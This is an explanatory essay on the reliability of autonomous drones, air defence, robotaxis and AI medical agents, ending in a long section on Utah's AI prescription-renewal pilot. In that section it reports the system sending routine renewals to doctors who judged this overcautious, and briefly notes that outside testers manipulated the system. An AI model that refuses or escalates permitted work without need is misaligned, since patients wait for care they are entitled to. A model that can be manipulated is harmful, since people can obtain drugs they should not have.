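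In one night, the care agent may have to do everything from routine adjustments to difficult judgments. It can adjust insulin through a feedback loop and follow a guideline for heart failure. When that guideline conflicts with the one for diabetes, it has to reason from medical knowledge, and if the patient wakes up breathless at 3 a.m., it has to judge whether the cause is her heart or a cold. Recognising that the usual rules no longer apply may be the hardest part, because a bad night caused by heart failure can begin like any other bad night.

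### The arithmetic of failure

Russell's advice to send three weapons instead of one can be turned into a sum. Take his 80% as each drone's chance of destroying the vehicle, and assume that the drones fail independently. The chance that all three miss is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, or 99.2%

Russell has sometimes suggested that even lower reliability is enough. In February 2023 he told the AI company Zeta Alpha that a weapon that works 50–60% of the time "is considered pretty good". He compared it with bullets in the Second World War, when soldiers fired more than 1,000, and possibly as many as 10,000, for every casualty. At 50%, an army would need seven drones to reach the same 99.2% chance that at least one works. If the drones are cheap, the army can make up for poor reliability by paying for more of them.

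The assumption of independence is the weak point. Copies of the same software are likely to make the same mistakes, and when one cause makes many copies fail together, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Suppose, as an illustration, that in one attack in ten the enemy has a decoy that fools every copy, and that each drone works 80% of the time otherwise. The chance of success with three drones is then:

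0.9 × 0.992 = 0.893, or 89.3%

Ten drones would raise that to just under 90%, and no number of identical drones could raise it above 90%. That may be good enough for an army, since 90% is the "one 9" that Russell said a weapon typically needs. But the decoy rate won't stay at one in ten if the enemy notices that the decoy works. An army would then need drones with different sensors or software more than it needed extra copies of the same drone.

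*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports what seems to be a similar case. On 5 November, three driverless cars from the taxi company Waymo entered an active construction closure on the Route 101 freeway near Burlingame, California. If the cars shared a flaw in how they recognised closures, a fourth car would probably have entered it too.

A care agent has to succeed on many days in a row, so its chances multiply in the other direction. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that it makes one decision a day and is right 99.9% of the time. Its chance of getting through a year without an error is:

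0.999³⁶⁵ = 0.694, or about 69%

Over five years the figure falls to 16%. If a doctor, a pharmacist or a second program catches nine errors in ten before they do harm, the chance of a year without a harmful error rises to 0.9999³⁶⁵, or about 96%, and the chance over five years rises to 83%. To match the three drones' 99.2% over five years, the agent could let through no more than about one harmful error in 230,000 days.

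| Illustrative case | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One drone at 80% | 80% |
| Three drones, independent failures | 99.2% |
| Three drones, a decoy fools all of them in one attack in ten | 89.3% |
| Care agent, one year, no errors | 69% |
| Care agent, one year, nine errors in ten caught | 96% |
| Care agent, five years, nine errors in ten caught | 83% |

These sums probably overstate the danger of the care agent's errors, because they treat every error as equally bad. A slightly high dose on Tuesday may only require a lower one on Wednesday. But the sums also understate the danger, because an agent that has misunderstood a patient may be wrong about her every day until someone notices. If the same number of errors came in runs of ten days, about 96% of years would have no errors, but ten wrong days in a row are far more dangerous than isolated errors for someone with a weak heart.

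The figure of nine in ten also depends on how different the second program is from the first. If it is a copy, it will tend to miss the same errors, and the 96% will fall back towards 69%. A hospital can't send three machines and accept any success, as the army can, because there is only one patient. It can ask three systems before it acts, but this helps only to the extent that the systems really differ.

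### Missed targets and wrong targets

The drone sums have so far counted one kind of failure, in which the weapon misses. Suppose that each drone also has a 5% chance of hitting a bystander, a figure chosen purely for illustration. If the army sends three, the chance of at least one such hit is:

1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, or about 14%

When each drone hits its target only half the time, seven are needed, and the chance that at least one of them hits the wrong thing is 30%. The extra drones make up for missed targets but also make such a mistake more likely. Error tolerance therefore applies only to missed targets. A commander can ignore a drone that falls in an empty field, but has no comparable way to make up for one that hits a bus.

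An army could reduce the danger to bystanders by sending its drones one at a time and stopping once the vehicle is destroyed. On the same figures, it would launch 1.24 drones on average and still succeed 99.2% of the time, and the chance of hitting a bystander would drop to about 6%. This only works if someone can see the result of each strike and the target doesn't drive away between strikes, so an army in a hurry may well send all three at once.

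Russell left bystanders out of his 80%. In Issues in Science and Technology, he argued that the debate about accuracy distracts from larger dangers, such as weapons cheap enough to kill on a huge scale. He also warned that civilian deaths could rise even with accurate weapons if armies used them more often or in less clear-cut settings. In the illustrative figures, an army that halved the risk from each drone to 2.5% but launched four times as many would hit twice as many bystanders.

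The comparison with cars is flawed because Russell's 80% is a rate of completed missions, while his standard for the car concerns mistakes that could kill someone. A robotaxi that gets stuck and makes its passenger late is more like a drone that misses its target, and one that runs someone over is more like a drone that hits a bystander. The weapon still has an advantage, because armies accept many more missed targets than taxi companies could accept abandoned rides. Its advantage is much smaller when it has to avoid harming the wrong people, unless its owners don't care about them.

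### Driverless cars arrived anyway

When Russell spoke to Zeta Alpha in early 2023, driverless cars were being tested in San Francisco, Phoenix and several Chinese cities, but not on a large scale. By November 2026, Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the rate is 0.01 per million miles, 95% lower than the 0.21 for human drivers. That is one serious crash per 100 million miles, so 99.999999% of miles pass without one. Russell didn't specify a unit for the eight 9s he expected of a self-driving car, but if the unit is a mile and a failure is a serious crash, Waymo's cars have reached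 eight 9s and human drivers fall short at about 99.99998%.

These are Waymo's own calculations, and they cover surface streets, not freeways. Waymo raises the human figures to account for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and acknowledges that no comparison is perfect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, did a separate study of about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the reductions by city as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own figure for injury crashes is 90%. The two studies presumably count different crashes, but both find the cars safer than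 human drivers in all three cities.

In Waymo's data, injury crashes at intersections are down by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes are down by only 48%. The smaller drop fits Cummings's complaint about cars that brake for obstacles that aren't there, although the figures don't show who was at fault.

So the need for high reliability delayed driverless cars for a long time but did not prevent them. Cummings traces the technology to a Pentagon research programme that ran from 2004 to 2007. At its end, the cars could only drive slowly around closed courses, and they had accidents. She nevertheless predicted in 2017 that the average American would probably have a driverless vehicle before soldiers on the battlefield did, because carmakers were spending about three times as much on research as the aerospace and defence industry.

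The car's problem has not gone away. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after the construction closure and another incident, in which one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the cars would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people for the service to expand. He also objected to calling them autonomous, because remote staff can step in when a car has trouble.

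Developers of a care agent could follow much the same route, beginning with a few illnesses in a few clinics and keeping doctors on call, but they would have more trouble collecting the evidence. At 15 miles an hour, Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 2,000 years of continuous driving. A fleet can cover that distance in a short time because each ride is brief and separate from the others. Reimer says even this record is hard to interpret, because the software keeps changing and many of the miles were driven by older versions. The problem would be worse for a care agent. A company could enrol 100,000 patients at once, but it would still have to wait five years to learn their five-year outcomes, and by then it would probably have replaced the software.

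## How well do machines that find and strike targets perform?

No army has published anything for its weapons like Waymo's comparison of 271 million driverless miles with the record of human drivers in the same cities. The clearest results come from scored contests in which software flew against skilled pilots, but the organisers left out most of what makes war difficult.

### Contests with human pilots

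In August 2020 DARPA held the finals of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams fought each other in simulated F-16s. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot wearing a virtual reality headset and won 5–0.

The rules favoured the software. It always had the other aircraft's exact position, whereas a pilot has to keep looking. Both sides had only guns, so neither faced missiles. Heron's program also did well by flying head-on at its opponent and firing, which US pilots are not allowed to do in training because the aircraft could collide. There was only one other aircraft in the sky, and it was always an enemy.

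DARPA then put AI pilots into a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. In September 2023 it flew dogfights against a piloted F-16 over California, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots on board could have taken over but didn't need to. When DARPA and the US Air Force announced the flights in April 2024, they did not say who had won. The main aim was to show that software trained by machine learning could fly safely and keep to the rules of combat training. The flights achieved this, but they don't show how well the software would perform in real combat.

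Drone racing is closer to what a small attack drone does, because the drone has to find its way with its own camera. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann and colleagues raced an autonomous quadcopter called Swift against three human champions on an indoor course with seven gates. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time. It lost eight races by hitting a gate or the other drone, and only two because it was slower. Kaufmann and colleagues warned that a change in lighting could disrupt its perception, and that it had not learned to recover from a crash, as human pilots can. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology with a single camera reached almost 96 km/h in Abu Dhabi and beat three former world champions of the Drone Champions League.

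So software can fly a small drone at speed towards a visible object at least as well as the best human pilots. But racing gates don't move, nobody disguises them, and the drone is always meant to fly through them. These races also had no smoke, fog or jamming.

### Why the software moved onto the drone

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are FPV ("first-person view") drones, whose pilots wear goggles showing live video from the drone. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, so a jammer can block either one.

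Drone makers first tried to avoid jamming by changing frequency. According to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, FPV drones in 2023 mostly used two radio bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were using frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither side had enough jammers to cover the whole range.

Both armies also had two more lasting solutions to jamming. One was a long, thin fibre-optic cable between the drone and its pilot, which nobody can jam. The other was terminal guidance, which lets the drone finish the attack without its pilot. Jamming therefore gave both armies a strong reason to want autonomy, but they did not depend on it, because the cable, despite its drawbacks, keeps a person in control until impact.

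Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, explained in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* that a drone with terminal guidance combines two functions. Target recognition helps the pilot pick out objects in the video and lock on to one. Navigation software then steers the drone to that object, even if the drone loses its link to the pilot. After the lock, the software only has to keep track of the object. It doesn't have to work out whether the object is an enemy truck or whether anyone should attack it. In Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard called this "task-level autonomy".

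The boundary between guiding a drone and choosing its target is less firm than it sounds, because the situation can change after the pilot picks the target. Bondar's longer study, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, gives an average lock-on distance of about 1 km in combat, up from 300 metres, with 2 km possible in ideal conditions. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36. In half a minute, a family could walk round a corner into the drone's path, and the pilot can't call off the attack if the link has failed.

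### Hit rates in Ukraine

The main public estimate, from the same study, is that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and described the improvement as three to four times.

These figures are reasonably consistent. If 10–20% of attacks succeed, an army needs five to ten drones on average for each success, and at 70–80% it needs fewer than one and a half. The study separately reports that units can often use one or two drones per target where they once used eight or nine. However, a rise from 10% to 70% would be a sevenfold improvement, so "three to four times" is right only if piloted drones were already succeeding nearly 20% of the time.

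They may have been doing better than that. RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, from a London defence think tank, covers 2024 and estimates that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. That means 20–40% got there. Against this baseline, the software would improve the odds by a factor of between about two and four. (The two think tanks may not have counted the same thing, since a drone can reach a tank without damaging it.)

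There are other reasons to be cautious about the 70–80% hit rate. Some of the people Bondar interviewed sell the software. A strike could also count as a success without hitting an exact point on the target, because Ukrainian forces expected these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius". AI-guided drones were also rare. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones, so they made up about 0.5% of the total. Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025) that the real number of AI-guided drones might be much higher, and estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. If the first few thousand went to the best units, or if those units saved them for suitable targets, the hit rate would have been high regardless of how much the software helped.

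The true effect could also vary between units. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, while learning to fly an FPV drone well takes far longer. A beginner who hits the target one time in ten has much more to gain from these functions than an expert who hits it four times in ten.

Hit rates also depend heavily on the target. Bondar says the software sees through some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that it also has problems with camouflage, fast-moving targets and bad weather. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that AI drones still couldn't hit moving trucks when a former Ukrainian commander-in-chief was predicting "totally ruthless" autonomous warfare by 2027. Air defences also reduce the number of hits. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air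 Defenses* cites a RUSI finding that only about a tenth of Ukraine's long-range drones get through to well-defended sites in Russia. Those are different weapons from FPV drones, and better target recognition would not help the ones shot down on the way.

Drones are still effective weapons. Molloy attributes about 80% of battlefield casualties to small drones, and Ukraine used more than 200,000 FPV drones a month in 2025. But at the time of Bondar's study, people were flying nearly all of them, and drones had already changed the war by being cheap and numerous before most had any AI on board.

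### Drones set to attack everything

With terminal guidance, a pilot chooses the target. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in which no person chose the targets. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026), ten quadcopters flew 3–5 km towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode", searching an area and attacking whatever they found.

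The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Soldiers later flew piloted drones over the area to check the results, which he put at "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The count doesn't support such a strong claim. If a separate drone hit each victim and the truck, three of the ten drones hit something, and nobody has explained what happened to the other seven. They may have crashed, missed, run out of battery or gone after the same targets as other drones. Nor did anyone report how many soldiers were in the area. Three hits would be an excellent result if there were only three possible targets, but a poor one if there were 30.

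Kokhanovskyy, who supplies drones and drone technology, is also the only named source for the test. He told reporters about it at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports that his current company did not take part, though he says he has first-hand knowledge of the test. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules, which forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and that he is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. He blames those rules for the project's lack of progress since the test. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded instead that the test must have shown the army it fights better with people in control, which would also explain why nobody repeated it.

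If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, these were autonomous weapons by any ordinary definition, because the software selected the targets after launch. But the instruction to attack everything made that much easier, because the software only had to tell a person or vehicle from a bush, not a Russian from a Ukrainian or a fighter from someone who was surrendering. The test therefore provides some evidence that drones can find and kill people without help, but almost no evidence about whether they can find the right people.

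The public record can miss a lot. Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reports that in March 2025, after her interviews, Bondar still thought "killer robots" had not reached the battlefield in Ukraine. According to Kokhanovskyy, they were already there in 2024.

An earlier case, in Libya, is still in dispute. In its 2021 report, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that in 2020, drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, had hunted down retreating soldiers loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, along with their convoys. It said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that the ones in Libya had been working autonomously at the time, though many news stories reported this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon.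 The manufacturer, STM, said the drone could not attack a person unless an operator pressed a button.

A Kargu-2 can fly with or without an operator, and the damage looks the same either way. To determine whether the drone had an operator, investigators would need its records or testimony from the people who launched it, and neither is public.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

Investigators had more evidence in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station there and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The main account is a New York Times investigation from 24 August, based on interviews with Ukrainian officials, drone experts and the specialists who examined the wreckage.

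Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence that no one was flying the drone:

- The Molniyas that struck the city carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone was one of about six flying together, and none of them was sending radio signals.
- Each contained a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer in the drone was not encrypted, so experts could see the terrain images it used to stay on course. They also said that its code showed which kinds of target it had learned to recognise.

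All of this comes from one side in the war. The Times reporters saw and photographed two wrecks with the Nvidia modules inside, but the article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. But Ukrainian accounts of these drones predate the deaths. Novinky's *Rusové v Záporoží hromadně nasadili autonomní drony s AI* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned a few days before the strike that Russia was using large numbers of Molniyas with AI, which could complete an attack under heavy jamming. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units had shot some down in late June. The case that the drone flew without an operator is therefore fairly strong.

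People programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station. Near the station, its software was supposed to pick the final target, probably the propane tanks, using what it had learned about such containers. This left more of the decision to the software than terminal guidance does as Ukrainian pilots use it, because no person had locked the drone on to a particular tank. It left much less to the software than in the Bakhmut drones because, as Robert Sparrow pointed out, people had chosen both the place and the type of object.

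The three deaths may have resulted from a crash rather than from the software's choice of target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. If so, it crashed before it reached the propane tanks. A pilot with a working video link might have flown over the building, so the lack of a pilot may well have caused the deaths. But the most important decision was people's decision to attack the petrol station, because even a drone that worked perfectly would have blown up the tanks there with people nearby.

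Castellanos-Jankiewicz also argues that when a drone flies without a link, nobody can check what it saw or targeted, even afterwards. Zaporizhzhia is a partial exception, since the experts recovered the drone's maps and code, but they could do so only because its makers had left the computer unencrypted. Ukraine encrypts its drones' software so that Russia can't copy it, which would also hinder anyone investigating a Ukrainian mistake.

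### Patriot and the problem of rare enemies

The mistakes of the Patriot, a much older American air defence system, are better documented. The Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and recommends which to shoot down. In automatic mode, it can fire without waiting for a person. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

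The first was a British Tornado, shot down on 23 March with both crew members killed. The system classified it as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide before they fired. A British inquiry found that the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the Patriot crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Ten days later a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre explains that an officer had only ordered the launchers to be made ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were.

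A person approved the first of these shots, which killed two people in the Tornado, but did not mean to fire the second. The Tornado deaths therefore show the risk of relying on human approval as much as the risk of automation.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It counted nine engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles, of which eight were successes and the ninth probably was. Judged by hits, this is close to perfect. But if the two friendly aircraft are included, the Patriots made 11 engagements, and two of them were wrong:

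2 ÷ 11 = 0.18, or 18%

The system rarely made mistakes, shooting down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000 over about 41,000 coalition sorties. But there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even this low error rate meant that a high share of its engagements were wrong.

A drone searching a town for soldiers would have the same problem. Suppose it comes across ten soldiers and 990 civilians, recognises 90% of the soldiers and mistakes 1% of the civilians for soldiers. It would attack nine soldiers and about ten civilians. More than half of its victims would be civilians, even though its developers could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 90%.

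Nobody can repeat the Patriot calculation for the drones in Ukraine, because the published hit rates count successes per launch and don't separate drones that fell in empty fields from any that struck the wrong people. The Bakhmut figures include no wrongful hits, but anyone checking by drone could easily have missed one. The drones were also instructed to attack everything, so the developers had no definition of a wrong target. The Patriot's mistakes became public partly because the victims were allied airmen, whose air forces wanted to know what had happened.

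Armies could collect better evidence by giving the same units both piloted and AI-guided drones, allocating them at random to similar targets and investigating every strike. If the software raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%, a couple of dozen launches of each kind would be enough to show it. Wrongful hits are presumably rarer, so studying them would need a larger trial. An army would need about 2,300 launches of each kind to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 1% from a rate of 2%, by the usual statistical standards. Ukraine was using more drones than that in a day in 2025. Finding out who was hit would be the hard part, since most strikes land on enemy-held ground.

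## How well do AI agents look after people's health?

Nobody seems to have published results from an AI agent that looked after chronically ill patients on its own for years. Researchers have tested parts of the work, mostly on invented patients, and Utah has let an AI system do one small part of it for real ones. Doctors can check each answer in these tests, so mistakes are much easier to see than in the hit rates from Ukraine, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone's health improved.

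Caring for the woman with diabetes and heart failure involves at least six jobs. Her agent has to take a history, which means finding out what has changed since they last spoke. It has to diagnose new problems, choose treatments and adjust them as her body responds. It also has to notice when she is getting worse and keep her engaged in her treatment.

### Which jobs models do well

Models are good at diagnosis when they are given all the facts. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave written descriptions of ten medical cases to three language models from 2024. The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time.

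Doctronic, an American company whose chatbot answers health questions, has compared its system with doctors in 500 remote urgent-care consultations, in a study co-written by both its founders. The company describes the results in a proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The system's top diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The treatment figure is probably higher because different diagnoses in urgent care often lead to the same treatment. A doctor may well recommend rest and fluids whether the patient has a cold or mild flu. But if the woman is breathless, she will need different drugs for a failing heart than for a chest infection.

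The best evidence on choosing treatments comes from a study of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), Google's researchers compared it with primary care doctors in simulated consultations over three visits. They found that AMIE's plans were "non-inferior", meaning not worse than the doctors' by more than a set margin, and that the doctors did not outperform it in any area. AMIE specified treatments and tests more precisely, and its decisions followed medical guidelines more closely at all three visits.

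Following guidelines is not quite the same as giving good care. The AMIE researchers point out that experienced doctors depart from guidelines more often than novices do. One reason to do so is that guidelines can conflict, as the woman's guidelines for heart failure and diabetes can. Three visits are also enough to test whether a model can use a new lab result, but not whether it can manage the gradual dose changes that her heart drugs need.

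AI agents seem weaker at noticing decline. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, contains 5,000 health conversations, scored against criteria that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to write. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical language models, the leading models doubled their average score within a year. But their worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average, and they were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. A care agent that makes a decision every day for five years will sometimes give one of its worst answers, which could be dangerous on the night when the woman wakes up breathless.

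There is little evidence on whether AI agents keep patients engaged. Matt Pavelle, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use of its prescription service was "off the charts". People evidently like getting prescriptions quickly, but repeat use doesn't show that they take their medicine.

Even professionals tire of software that interrupts too often. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, first gave its staff reminders based on decision trees, but these couldn't cope with the variety of cases staff saw in a day. Penda then tried a language model as an assistant. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda found some improvements in care, but still had to work out how the assistant could step in at important moments without wearing staff out with alerts. An agent that messaged the woman about every blood sugar reading would soon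 have the same problem.

### Where the right answer gets lost

The models that Bean and colleagues tested did much worse when ordinary people used them. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine having the symptoms in one of the ten cases. Each participant chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they were worried about. Three groups could consult a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

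| Stage | How often a relevant condition came up |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole case | 94.9% |
| The model talks to a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| The participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users, so on this measure, people would have been better off without the models.

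On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points before the model had mentioned the illness, and by at least another 34 afterwards. Much of the early loss came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 participants left out important facts in their first message, and only seven of them mentioned further symptoms later. The later loss came from how people used the answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

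The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Poor communication therefore explains most of the failures to name the illness, but much less of the errors in deciding what to do. Even when given the whole case, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. Accuracy was only about 12 points lower when real people consulted them. People with and without models did about equally well, choosing correctly 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for guessing.

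A care agent's advice about what to do matters more than its diagnosis. At 3 a.m. the woman needs to know whether to go to hospital, and she can get a diagnosis there.

Standard tests did not predict these results. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions in cases where the people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did well on different cases. This is also a reason for some caution about AMIE's results, because anyone who plays a patient from a script knows which symptoms matter.

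Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good model. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and in both cases did worse than the AI alone. So giving a doctor the final say does not guarantee a better answer, just as having a crew approve the Patriot's fire did not prevent the loss of the Tornado.

The British experiment may exaggerate the difficulty for a care agent. Its participants were not ill or frightened, and the model had no earlier information about any of them. An agent that had looked after the woman for a year would already have a record of her heart condition, and it would detect her weight rising from trapped fluid even if she didn't mention it. It would depend less than a chatbot does on how she described her symptoms, but it would still have to persuade her to go to hospital.

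### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions. The contract, signed in October 2025, waives some state rules for 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more months.

A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. She then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working, and any side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent lab tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, the system can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and send it to a pharmacy. If they don't, it passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer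 it to a doctor.

Handling a refill request is close to a narrow task, with one drug, a fixed set of questions and three possible results. Doctors object that the task is broader than it looks. The American College of Physicians wrote to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board that a refill request can be an important chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

The woman's case shows how that could happen. The contract listed 192 drugs that the system could renew, including pioglitazone, a diabetes drug that can overload a weak heart. Suppose she began taking it before her heart started to fail. When she asks for a renewal, the right response is to reconsider her diabetes treatment, which the system isn't allowed to do. It can pass her to a doctor, but only if it finds out about her heart. If nobody has diagnosed the heart failure, the only clue may be swollen ankles that she blames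 on the heat.

The system can't get some useful evidence. A source in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the system can't. The patient's usual doctor might spot a problem but doesn't get an alert about the renewal. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, though it does send the information to the pharmacy database. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's later slides for the licensing board, *Healthcare AI*, list stronger requirements on records among the changes to the pilot.

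### What the first five months showed

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when doctors reviewed every decision. They work out roughly like this for every 100 requests:

| What the AI system did | What the doctors thought | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 66 |
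| Recommended renewal | The first doctor wanted more information, but a second was satisfied | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor was satisfied | 2 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | The doctor agreed that this was necessary | 19 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | The doctor thought this was overcautious | 9 |

These are good results for a new system, and when it disagreed with doctors, it was usually more cautious than they were. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's data sheet, in which the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other.

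Doctronic's way of counting agreement makes the system look a little better than it is. A second doctor reviewed a renewal only when the first had doubts, so second opinions could raise the approval rate from 91% to 97% but not lower it. Second doctors would presumably have questioned some of the accepted renewals if they had reviewed those too. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since arranged an independent review.

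A more serious problem is that the doctors judged each renewal by the information the AI system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention her swollen ankles, the doctor reading the file wouldn't know about them either, and the doctor and the system would both approve the renewal. Bean and colleagues found such omissions in more than half of the conversations they read. Agreement between the doctors and the system can't reveal them, so someone would have to interview or examine a sample of the patients again.

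Small error rates also add up for people who take several drugs. If the woman renewed five medicines every 90 days, she would need about 20 renewals a year. Neither doctor was satisfied with 3% of the renewals that the system recommended, so if such cases arose independently, her chance of having at least one in a year would be:

1 − 0.97²⁰ = 0.456, or about 46%

Most of Doctronic's disagreements with doctors would probably do no harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the company had rated them as carrying no more than minor to moderate risk. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

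That record is encouraging but weak evidence about autonomy. A licensed professional had to authorise every renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so the record reflects the AI system and a doctor working together. The numbers are also small, as the review of every renewal in advance covers only the first 250 patients. Even if none of them were harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level.

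Outside testers also found ways to manipulate the system. The state judged that these posed little danger to typical users and said that the system had hard stops to prevent it from dispensing controlled substances. Some patients will want drugs that they shouldn't have, although a care agent faces no enemy comparable to a tank crew with decoys.

Doctronic still needed advance review for every prescription renewal when Fierce Healthcare published its article, seven months into the pilot. Once that stage ends, the contract requires doctors to check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone out, and then a monthly sample of 5–10%. Fierce Healthcare instead reports a check of 10% of cases for those 1,000 patients, which would miss about nine in ten of the rare mistakes that matter most.

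### Who answers for a mistake?

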